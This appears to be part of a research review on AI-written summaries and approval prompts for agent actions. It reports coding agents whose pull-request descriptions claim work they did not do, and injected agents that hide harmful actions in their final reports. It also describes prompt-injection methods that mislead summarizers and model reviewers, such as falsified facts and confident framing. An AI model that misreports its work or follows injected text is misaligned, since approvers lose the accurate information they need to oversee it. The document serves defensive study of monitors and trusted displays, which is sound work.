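A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of code changes into a software project, and the people in charge of the project decide whether to accept it. It includes a written description, and reviewers can open the exact changes. When a model writes the description, reviewers make a real approval decision with the model's summary beside the full record, although the project can usually reverse a merge.

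Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored how well descriptions matched the code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. The score reflected whether the description was long enough for the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its language fitted the type of task. They classified 406 descriptions (1.7%) as clearly mismatched. In a check against human judgments, the score identified only 55% of the mismatches, so the true share is probably higher.

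In the mismatched or partly mismatched pull requests that the researchers examined by hand, the most common problem was that the description listed changes the agent had not made (45.4%). Another 22.0% had descriptions that left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or generic text.

| Agent | Mismatched descriptions | Accepted when mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
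| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 406 of 23,247 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Reviewers accepted mismatched pull requests far less often, and those they merged took an average of 55.8 hours instead of 16.0. Much of the difference in acceptance comes from Copilot, so it doesn't by itself show that reviewers catch bad descriptions. Excluding Copilot, reviewers accepted 62% of mismatched pull requests, compared with the 83% expected from the other agents' usual rates. This reduces the gap from 52 points to about 20.

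Many of Copilot's mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished. In about three-quarters of them, the description claimed changes that Copilot had not made, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer who closes an empty pull request is responding to the missing code, whatever the description says. The association between mismatches and acceptance remained after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, task type and size of the change, but none of these measures whether the work was complete.

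The style of a description is just as hard to separate from the work it describes. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from the same dataset. Codex used the most headings and lists and had the highest merge rate, 82.6%, compared with 43.0% for Copilot. But Codex also made smaller changes, and half of its completed pull requests were closed or merged within about a minute. Few people could review code that quickly, so many users had probably decided before the pull request existed.

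A pull request may be merged without anyone reading its description. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of these 33,596 pull requests had no recorded review and only 16% showed any human participation, though people can read a pull request without leaving a comment. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which averages across projects so that the largest do not dominate, found that the share of agents' pull requests without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, compared with about 14% for human work.

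An older study comes closer to isolating the summarizer's effect. In 2023, GitHub tested Copilot for Pull Requests, which wrote descriptions of the changes developers submitted but had no control over the code. *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) compared 18,256 pull requests that used the tool with 54,188 from the same projects that did not. The projects had merged 84% of those that used it and 71% of those that did not.

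Developers chose when to use the tool, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Xiao and colleagues weighted the data to balance 17 characteristics, including the size of the change and the author's experience. Among pull requests that had been merged or closed, the odds of a merge were about 2.5 times as high with the tool before this adjustment and 1.57 times as high after it. Without the tool, 76% of these pull requests were merged, and an odds ratio of 1.57 would raise that to about 83%. Reviews with the tool were also 19.3 hours shorter on average after adjustment.

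Measured differences between the groups explained much of the original gap, and unmeasured ones, such as how well the author had tested the code, could explain some or all of the rest. The adjustment may also have removed part of the tool's real effect, because it balanced the groups on description length, which the tool changed (the median was 1,825 characters with it and 343 without), and on the number of comments, which a clearer description might reduce.

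Even if the tool did cause more merges, its descriptions could have helped reviewers understand good code faster or made them less careful with bad code. We can't tell which from merge rates, because the study did not record which changes deserved to be merged. A project could find out by turning the tool on for a random half of its pull requests and comparing how many merged changes later caused problems in each half. Choi and colleagues randomized review summaries for car buyers in a similar way.

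## Security tests in which the explanation is the target

Most of the wrong descriptions that coding agents wrote in these sessions and pull requests were probably accidental. Security researchers test what happens when an outsider tries to make the description wrong.

Outsiders can influence a summarizer through the text it reads. To describe the deletion of 300 files, it reads their names, and anyone who can save a file to the shared drive can choose one of those names. To mention that 12 files have no backup, it must read the backup records, which may include other people's notes. A summarizer that reads only the tool call is exposed to less outside text, but it cannot warn about missing backups. Every extra source makes its summaries more useful but gives outsiders another place to put a prompt injection. Kodathala and colleagues note that researchers have publicly reported released coding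 tools whose approval prompts did not match what the tools then did.

### Corrupting the policy, the summarizer or both

A harmful action goes ahead only if the policy proposes it and the approver allows it:

$$\text{harmful actions carried out} = \text{harmful requests} \times \text{unsafe approval rate}$$

An outsider who corrupts the policy increases the number of harmful requests, and one who corrupts the summarizer increases the unsafe approval rate. In an invented example, the policy mistakenly proposes 10 harmful actions in every 1,000, and approvers who read honest summaries allow 20% of the harmful ones.

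| What the outsider corrupts | Harmful requests | Unsafe approval rate | Harmful actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Policy only | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Summarizer only | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Both | 50 | 90% | 45 |

If the outsider corrupts only the policy, the approver reads an accurate description of a bad action. She can refuse it if the description includes the fact that makes it bad.

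Corrupting only the summarizer adds no harmful requests, so the damage from wrong approvals is limited to the policy's own mistakes, here 10 actions. Those mistakes can still be serious. For example, if the policy wrongly includes the 12 files without a backup, an accurate summary may be the last chance to save them.

A corrupted summarizer can also make a good action look bad. For example, an outsider might want a user to refuse a security update. Because harmful requests are rare in this example, false alarms can change many more decisions than false reassurance. If false alarms cut the approval rate for legitimate actions from 95% to 60%, approvers refuse about 350 additional useful actions.

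Sometimes the policy makes no mistake, and the danger comes entirely from the context. Suppose all 300 files have backups, so the deletion is exactly what the user asked for, but the backup records include a notice that the backup server will be wiped tonight. The tool call contains no sign of this. The user would refuse if she knew about the notice, but if the summarizer leaves it out, she will approve the deletion and lose the files.

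An outside attacker who corrupts both the agent and the summarizer chooses the action and its description. This is easiest where one model does both jobs, as in Claude Code, because the same injected text can affect both. A separate summarizer, like the one OpenAI tried in Codex, doesn't read most of that text, but it still reads the tool call's arguments, which a corrupted agent writes.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that measured this combined case. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to manipulate 13 models through text that the models read while working. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the agent's final message to the user also had to meet conditions such as giving no sign of the action. In one scenario, an agent that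 was supposed to look for urgent email marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%), and the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on what a single attempt can achieve, because participants saw the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. But real attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, about 140 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. The messages in this competition reported finished work, so the users had no chance to refuse.

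### Explanations of image classifiers

Before language-model agents existed, researchers showed that an explanation can change while the decision stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, studied programs that label photographs. Several methods explain the label with a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. They changed images too slightly for people to notice. The program gave the same label, but the heat map highlighted a different part of the picture. Ghorbani and colleagues warned that a doctor might use such a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

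In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019), the researchers chose the new explanation in advance. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its heat map looked like the one for a cat. They achieved similar results with six explanation methods and four types of network, and the program's classification never changed.

Their mathematical account starts from the simplest kind of heat map, which shows the direction in which changing the pixels would change the program's output fastest. All the images that produce the same output form a surface, and this direction is at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it leaves the output unchanged but turns the direction a long way. For two nearby images *p* and *p*₀ with the same output, the change in the heat map *h* has a limit:

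$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}| \times d(p, p_0)$$

Here *d* is the distance between the images along the surface, and λ_max measures the surface's sharpest bend in that area. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore proposed calculating heat maps from a smoothed version of the network, whose surface bends less. In their experiments, this recovered the original explanations.

A fixed calculation ties the heat map to the network and limits what it can show, but a language model can put any sentence about any action in a summary. However, an approver can check a written claim about backups against the records, while a doctor has no record of which pixels mattered to compare with the heat map.

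### How often injected text alters a summary

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) came close to testing a corrupted summarizer on its own. GPT-4o-mini read records of network traffic and reported to a security analyst. The model could not run commands, call tools or delete evidence, so an outsider could gain only by changing the report. Such records are especially exposed because they contain text that attackers send. Each test condition included 120 records of attacks, all with injected text.

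Without defences, the most effective of four kinds of injected text changed 96% of summaries. The affected summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. The rate was still 38% when the model could only choose between prepared statements. Averaged over all four kinds, the rate was 38% without defences and 16% with the prepared statements. One kind of text changed no summaries, which suggests that the model rarely left out an attack on its own.

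Almost none of the changed summaries in the 96% condition explicitly labelled the attack as harmless, so a monitor that looked only for false labels would have missed nearly all of them. Summaries were also easier to corrupt than simple labels, for which the average rate without defences was 21%. A summary involves more choices about what to mention and how strongly to put it, and each can go wrong. The test used synthetic records and one small model that is now old, so the percentages may not apply to current summarizers.

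The success rate of injected text varied widely among the five models tested in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026). The models turned industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and inspection notes, into standard reports, and the injected text had its intended effect in 65% of 3,000 trials. The researchers put the text in the model's instructions in some trials and in the source document in others. The rate was 57% when the text was in the source document, the more likely route to a summarizer. Overall rates were 84% to 90% for three small open models, 56% for GPT-4o and 11% for a Claude Sonnet model.

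The Claude model never obeyed text telling it to override its instructions, and it left out information in 5% of the trials designed to make it do so. But it accepted falsified facts in 45% of trials, and these cases made up about 85% of its failures. GPT-4o accepted them every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false fact looks like an ordinary correction, which models often have good reason to accept. A summarizer could therefore refuse every suspicious command and still repeat a false entry from the backup records.

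Some successful injections would not mislead an approver. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, hid instructions in about 140 web pages and found that these instructions influenced 29% of summaries by Llama 4 Scout and 16% by Gemma 9B. One influenced summary was in the voice of a pirate, which a reader would notice immediately.

Injected text on real websites has been much less effective than text written for experiments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 100 examples from public web pages on 13 models as they summarized those pages. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. Long pages sometimes caused a model to fail before it produced a usable summary, which lowered the rate. When the researchers supplied only the plain text of the page, which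 rarely caused failures, the rate was 3.9%.

The 1.6% figure is probably the better guide to what a summarizer encounters on an ordinary web page, while the 96% figure better indicates what a skilled attacker might achieve against a weak summarizer. Website owners wrote the real examples for any model that visited, whereas Pandey and Bhujang wrote theirs for one task. About 87% of the injected text in the web study was invisible to visitors, so an approver who opened the page to check a summary that seemed odd would usually see nothing wrong. The commercial models explicitly pointed out the injected text in 25% of runs. In six runs across all the models, a model recognized the text as an injection and followed it anyway.

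A summarizer's verdict may also shift while its factual description barely changes. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that text injected into papers clearly changed most model reviewers' ratings but had little effect on their summaries. The researchers measured how similar the summaries were in overall meaning to those written by human reviewers, and one missing fact would barely change that measure. Still, an injection with a similar effect on an approval summary could leave "12 files without a backup" in the text and add "safe to approve".

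### Reviewers who can also see the work

Several experiments have tested model reviewers that had both the work and a misleading account of it.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) used 800 records of agents doing tasks on websites. Each record contained the agent's actions, screenshots and stated reasoning. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning, then asked nine models whether the agent had completed the task. When the rewritten reasoning claimed progress that had not happened, GPT-4o and one other model accepted failed tasks 20 to 30 percentage points more often. Making the reasoning sound more confident, without adding false claims, typically raised the rate of wrong acceptances by 5 to 10 points.

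This comes close to measuring the steering effect, except that the reviewers judged finished work. False claims had several times the effect of a confident style, even though the reviewers had screenshots that contradicted them. Models that were better at interpreting images were less affected. Warning the models not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase caused by false progress claims from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

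In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 misleading descriptions for each of 150 code changes that brought back known security flaws. The model reviewers could read the code and search the rest of the project before deciding. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, reviewed all 2,250 combinations, and 1,062 (47%) got approval from at least one model. Some kinds of description got through much more often than others, although they accompanied the same code changes.

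Melo and colleagues then tested eight models on those 1,062 proposals. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 cited the security problem as their reason for rejection in more than 80% of cases for some kinds of flaw, but in only 30% and 20% of cases, respectively, for one kind of memory error. Giving a reviewer access to the code therefore protects less against flaws the reviewer has trouble recognizing.

Other studies of code review differ on how much the surrounding text matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues in which claims about a piece of code's author or earlier test results influenced all eight models. The claims affected the models' willingness to report a flaw (the criterion, in signal detection terms) more than their ability to distinguish flawed code from sound code (*d′*).

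The same review cites Alexopoulos and colleagues, who hid 32 of 33 real flaws from automated reviewers by repeatedly refining the accompanying text. Their cruder attempts could backfire by making the reviewers suspicious, as also happened in the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues. Thornton, by contrast, found no significant effect of misleading comments on leading models, but tested only 100 samples, too few to rule out a small effect. Reviewers face a much harder test from an attacker who can keep rewriting the text until it works than from a fixed set of comments.

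### Narrated views and trusted cards

Kodathala and colleagues compared how model approvers act when shown only the agent's description and when shown a trusted card generated from the actual tool call. Fifteen recent models from nine companies each judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. Every prompt included the user's original request and an instruction to approve only what the user had asked for.

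The researchers controlled both the action and its description in the harmful requests, so these tests cover the case in which an outside attacker has corrupted both. In one test, a user asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent's call also sent the report to an outsider, whom the description did not mention. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

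The table gives the results for all requests. In the last row, a refusal counts as an approval if the model's reason mentioned placeholder text in the test item. The *d′* and *c* values come from the approval rates.

| What the models saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narration only | 30% | 0% | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| Trusted card with the narration in a labelled box | 98% | 16% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
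| The same card, not counting placeholder refusals | 92% | 2% | 3.5 | −0.3 |

Most of the harmless refusals came from a flaw in the test. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled message bodies with strings such as "report placeholder". The card showed these strings but the narration did not, and some models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the requested report. They raised this objection in 88 of the 103 harmless refusals. The other 15 all concerned one payment, whose memo referred to an earlier credit that the user had not mentioned.

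The models became much more willing to refuse when they saw the card. They also got better at telling the two kinds of request apart, especially if the placeholder refusals don't count. The *d′* of 2.6 for the narration is rough, because it depends on the correction for a refusal rate of exactly zero. It also averages over very different items. The models never refused the nine harmful requests whose narration contained no sign of the problem, but they refused 96% of the time on three others whose narration repeated a suspicious web address. With a different mix of requests, the 30% could have been much higher or lower.

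Every model refused more harmful requests with the card (90% to 100%) than with the narration (13% to 52%). Gemini 4 Argon, which had the highest refusal rate with the narration, refused every harmful request and no harmless ones with the card. The card worked least well when the call contained a plausible but wrong value, but the models still refused 88% of those requests.

The card supplied facts that the narration had omitted or misstated, so the 68-point gap between them is not an effect of phrasing. The gap shows how much control a summarizer has when its text is the approver's only source of information about the action, but not how approvers would respond to two honest descriptions or to one that made a harmless action look dangerous.

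In a separate comparison, Kodathala and colleagues tested more directly what the agent's narration adds when the card already shows the facts. They removed the narration and had the same models judge the requests again. For each model, at most two of the 34 decisions changed. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* were much easier to mislead, but they were older models that had to find the truth in a series of screenshots. Kodathala's models had a short typed list of the call's contents, and the card labelled the agent's text as untrusted.

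### Simulated approvers

To explore how people might respond, Kodathala and colleagues wrote simple programs that approve or refuse according to fixed rules, and used no human participants. They tested the programs on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some of which include a prompt injection. In 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected one, the agent requested the injected action while claiming to do what the user wanted. The table shows how often the injected action went ahead.

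| Simulated approver | Narrated card | Trusted card with narration | Trusted card without narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares whatever the card shows with the user's task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes any narration on the screen | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The remaining 3% were actions that the system allowed without requiring approval, such as opening a web page, so no approval display could have stopped them.

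The results follow largely from the programs' rules. A program that always treats the narration as true ignores the rest of the card, so its rate had to return to 54%. The program that compares the card with the task already has the correct answer, and Kodathala and colleagues call it better than any person. The experiment measures how often the injected action would succeed if approvers followed these rules, but not how often approvers actually follow them.

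The two programs still give a useful range. If half of all decisions followed each rule, about 29% of the injected actions would go ahead with the narration on the card and about 4% without it. In this test, removing the narration did not worsen the careful approver's decisions, and it protected the credulous approver almost completely. The 15 language models behaved like the careful approver. The earlier experiments on advice and automation suggest that people would often fall between the two, particularly when busy.

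In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested people, though not with approval prompts. They showed 205 participants 40 questions each, along with an AI's answer and explanation for every question. The AI's answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale and gave a reason for their rating. They cited the explanation about 65% of the time, and in those cases average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they cited their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

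The near-equal trust in right and wrong answers partly results from how Fan and colleagues grouped the ratings. Someone who spotted a wrong answer would often have credited their own knowledge, so their rating would not count among those based on the explanation. The experiment also compared persuasive explanations of wrong answers with explanations of right ones, so it does not show how much the persuasive wording added. But the benefit of prior knowledge fits what Jones and colleagues found with students. An approver at least knows what she asked the agent to do, which should help her notice if the prompt names an unexpected recipient.

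## Tests of displays and procedures that limit the summarizer

An approver can check an action against what she asked for only if the prompt names the real recipient, files or amount. Trusted rendering, the method that produces a trusted card, is meant to guarantee that the prompt names them. Researchers have tested such displays mostly on programs and language models. Several other procedures might limit a summarizer, such as asking for a second summary, but the evidence on them comes from tasks other than approvals.

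### How trusted rendering works

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, sets four conditions. Trusted code must generate the display from the real action, the display must include the facts that matter for security, the agent must be unable to alter the display or answer the prompt, and no other action may run under the approval. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway on similar principles. For the deletion of 300 files, it would work like this:

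1. The agent sends its deletion call to the gateway, which runs on a separate computer that the agent cannot control. The agent has no other way to delete files on the drive.
2. The gateway decodes the call into a standard list of its contents, including all 300 paths. The agent's explanation is not part of this list.
3. The gateway generates a card from the list and displays it where the agent cannot click, such as on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent goes in a box labelled as untrusted.
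4. If the user approves, her phone signs a digest of the list, a short code that changes if even one path changes. The gateway runs only the call it has stored, and runs it once.

If the agent swapped in 300 different paths after the approval, their digest would not match the signed one, and the gateway would block the call.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that carry out an agent's tool calls. They could measure how well eight of them bind an approval to a specific action. In four of those eight, the action could change between approval and execution.

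A standard passkey on the phone signs a code without showing the action it stands for, so the user relies on the web page to show that action correctly. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, the phone added no measurable protection beyond a trusted display on the agent's own computer, though it should help if an attacker takes over that computer.

### Digital signatures and payments

The same problem arose with digital signatures. A person who signs a contract electronically reads text on a screen, but her computer signs the bits of a file, and a tampered display could show her text that doesn't match the file. Security researchers want a property they call "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that this can never be literally true, since the signer sees only one of many possible representations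 of the bits. An approval card is also only one representation of a tool call, and someone has to decide what it includes.

EU payment rules tie a customer's approval to a specific amount and payee. Under Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a payment provider must make the payer aware of both and tie the authentication code to them. Changing either one invalidates the code, so a customer's approval of €50 for an electricity company cannot authorize €5,000 for someone else. The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering. According to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), the EU is replacing the directive behind this rule, and the Council adopted its position on the successor laws on October 29, 2026.

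For a batch of payments, the code must match the total amount and the payees, but the article does not explicitly require it to match each payee's share. An agent's card could have a similar gap, because "300 files, 2 GB in total" would be accurate for many different lists of files.

Payments are unusually easy to display because the payer mostly needs to know the amount and the payee. Weng points out that a user can see an agent's entire command and still not understand it. Trusted code therefore has to translate the command into its consequences, possibly while a corrupted agent tries to disguise them.

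Binding also covers only the call itself, not other events the call may set off. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested Claude Code in a software project where a script ran automatically before each commit (a recorded change to the code). The user had approved one exact commit command. The agent ran that command unchanged, but in 9 of 20 runs the script added edits to a notes file that the command did not mention. Wang set up the project to allow this, so the 45% rate does not show how often it happens in practice. Nobody had corrupted the agent, and a token that bound the approval to the exact command made no significant difference. To warn the user, the card would also have had to describe the script.

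### Missed dangers and needless prompts

Weng's prototype decodes commands, generates the display text and binds the approval. It relies on other software to intercept every action and provide a channel the agent cannot tamper with. When the prototype detects a danger, such as a command that runs code from the internet, it displays the danger and requests approval. It also requests approval when it cannot determine what a command does, and labels the command "uninspectable". Commands it classifies as safe run without a prompt, and this classification depends on a list of trusted tools.

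Weng tested the prototype on two public collections that other people had written, one of 1,330 known abuses of ordinary command-line tools and one of 28,798 examples of normal use.

| Prototype's response | Known abuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| States a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Labels the command "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Lets it run without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

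The prototype showed a prompt for 90.0% of the abuses and 95.9% of the normal commands, so a prompt alone did not indicate danger. The "uninspectable" label was more common on normal commands than on abuses. Warnings of a specific danger were more informative, appearing more than three times as often on abuses as on normal commands, and some of the normal commands that triggered them, such as deletions, deserved a prompt anyway.

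Both headline figures probably understate how well the prototype would work in practice. Of the 133 abuses that ran without a prompt, 85 wrote to temporary folders, 19 created files that would become dangerous only if a later step used them, and 8 were harmless operations such as creating a folder. The other 21, or 1.6% of all abuses, were clearer failures. The 87.0% comes from a collection that covers 6,503 tools, most of which were not on the trusted list. A developer who uses 30 tools every day could add those to the list and see far fewer prompts.

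But every abuse that ran without a prompt used a trusted tool, so a longer list would also let more abuses through. Changing the list mainly shifts the criterion, while better analysis can improve sensitivity. When Weng taught the prototype to recognize more kinds of risky file access, the share of abuses that ran without a prompt fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. Weng compares this work to a treadmill because new abuses will need new rules.

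A designer's own tests can miss such gaps. The prototype stopped all 22 malicious cases that Weng wrote, but an earlier version had also caught all of Weng's own cases while letting common abuses through.

An accurate display may still not help the approver understand the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that shows the exact command to run a set-up script, although the script could contain any code. Weng's prototype reads scripts like this and reports the dangers it finds, which helps only if the approver understands them. Weng did not test this on people. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests when the display stated the consequence and linked to the evidence.

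### A model approver that never reads the agent's explanation

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic replaces the human approver with a classifier. Many actions never reach the classifier, because Claude Code automatically allows reading files and editing them inside the project. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of earlier calls.

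The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a fast yes-or-no decision about whether to block an action, and Anthropic instructs it to err toward blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons about the same material and can reverse the decision. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and 1,000 simulated leaks of private data.

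| Stages used | Ordinary actions blocked | Unauthorized actions allowed | Simulated leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage made the classifier more lenient but also better at telling harmful actions from legitimate ones. If the ordinary actions count as legitimate and the 52 unauthorized ones as harmful, *d′* rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 and *c* falls from about 0.1 to −0.8.

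The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any unauthorized actions that nobody noticed. Those might be harder or easier to classify.

Withholding the agent's prose keeps out persuasive claims, such as that the user had already approved the action, and withholding tool results keeps out injected text from files and web pages. The classifier did worse on the unauthorized actions when Anthropic gave it both the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suggests that the agent's framing was partly responsible, but a longer transcript is also harder to read, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Removing the agent's prose from Kodathala and colleagues' trusted card barely changed the models'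 decisions, so the prose may matter less when an approver has a short, accurate list of the facts.

Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the tool calls. This version missed the fewest unauthorized actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The decision depends on what the user wants, and misreading that also causes mistakes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Weng cites a stress test by Ji and colleagues in which auto mode missed many more risky actions when the scope of the user's request was ambiguous.

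Withholding tool results can deprive the classifier of facts it needs. In the deletion example, it would receive the 300 paths and the user's instruction to delete only files with a backup, but not the backup records if the agent had looked them up with a tool. It might block the deletion as a precaution, but it could not identify the 12 unprotected files. A trusted program could check the records and pass on only the number of unprotected files, which would supply the missing fact while letting in very little outside text.

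### Deciding before reading the summary

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

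The experiment did not involve agent approvals, and the veterinary radiologists who recorded their own reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, even when it was right. An approver can make a decision before reading the summary only if she has another source of information. A trusted card could show her the 300 paths and the instruction she gave, which might prompt her to ask about backups.

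*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports a related test that used AI models instead of people. Agents operating phones had to respond to permission pop-ups during a task. Adding an instruction to consider whether the task required the permission greatly reduced unnecessary grants by the more permissive models. With this instruction, the Gemini and Qwen models still granted most of the permissions their tasks required, but the GPT and Doubao models refused more of them.

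A four-step checklist nearly eliminated unnecessary grants in every model, but also substantially reduced necessary ones. In the last step, the agent had to deny anything not strictly necessary, so the checklist probably worked partly by making the agent more likely to refuse. A checklist for human approvers might work better if they had to state a fact, such as how many files have no backup, and then decide for themselves.

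### Templates, second summaries and opposed summaries

A fixed template removes the summarizer's choice of words. The trusted card is effectively a template, because the same call always produces the same text. That part of the prompt therefore has no steering effect on a given action.

The developer still chooses the template's wording, and "96% are backed up" would favour approval on every such request. A template can instead give both figures, as in "288 files with a backup, 12 without". Presenting both sides nearly removed the framing effect in the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. A developer can also test a template once on many people, which is impossible with text that a model writes afresh for each request. However, people may habituate faster to prompts that always look the same.

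Neither Kodathala and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues compared a template with free text that stated the same facts, so the claim that fixed wording helps by itself is an inference.

The evidence on adding a second independent summary is mostly theoretical. Suppose two summarizers each fail to mention missing backups in 20% of harmful requests. If their omissions are independent, both fail in only 4%. But if half of each summarizer's omissions occur because the backup records they both read are incomplete, both fail in about 11%. An injection in those records could also corrupt both summaries. A second summarizer is therefore most useful if it draws on a different source, and using only a different model would help less.

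More summaries also produce more false alarms and give the approver more to read. If two summarizers each wrongly warn about 5% of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent, the approver sees a false warning on nearly 10% of those requests. Software could show the second summary only when the two disagree on a fact, but none of these studies tested this on approvals. In Skitka's flight simulator, adding a second crew member did not clearly change how often people followed the aid's mistakes, although both members used the same aid.

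Opposed summaries, one for approval and one against, have better experimental support, though from another task. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people answer questions about a text they had not read. These judges were right 84% of the time when two people who had read the text argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when a single adviser argued for an answer that was correct half the time. The advisers could support their claims with short quotations from the text. However, the two-sided explanations that Si and colleagues tested worked no better overall than Wikipedia passages alone.

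An opposing summarizer could point out the missing backups, which the approver might not think to check. But if only one request in 100 is harmful, it would have to argue against 99 harmless requests for each harmful one. Approvers would either refuse useful work or learn to ignore the objections. Using the opposing summarizer only for irreversible or unusual actions would reduce this problem.

### Planted prompts and fewer prompts

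People may overlook harmful requests partly because such requests are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in images that resembled baggage X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Planting harmful-looking requests that do nothing if approved would make bad requests less rare and give approvers feedback when they miss one. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback taught students to distrust a bad adviser.

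Anthropic's experiment with planted commands measured refusals but did not test whether planted prompts make people more careful. To make approvers more careful with summaries in particular, some planted prompts would need to show a reassuring summary next to a trusted fact that contradicts it.

Measuring one person's unsafe approval rate takes many such tests. An approver who refuses all 20 planted requests could still have a true rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 refusals in a row, that limit falls to about 5%. Frequent tests also add prompts and may lead people to dismiss a real danger as another test.

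Too many prompts can make people stop reviewing actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompts did not explain what the command would do.

Wang and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the number of prompts, such as grouping related actions into a single decision or letting users set rules in advance. The EU payment regulation has a comparable exemption, which lets a provider skip the extra check on a remote payment of up to €30 as long as the payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The running limit keeps someone from avoiding the check by splitting a large payment into many small ones.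 An agent could follow a similar rule for deletions and prompt the user once it has deleted a certain number of files.

Automatically clearing harmless requests should also change how the approver treats the rest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and software safely clears 900 of the harmless ones. Of the 100 requests left, 10 are harmful. If a wrong approval is 50 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the best threshold for approval, β\*, rises from about 0.5 to about 5.6, so the approver should demand much stronger evidence that a request is safe.

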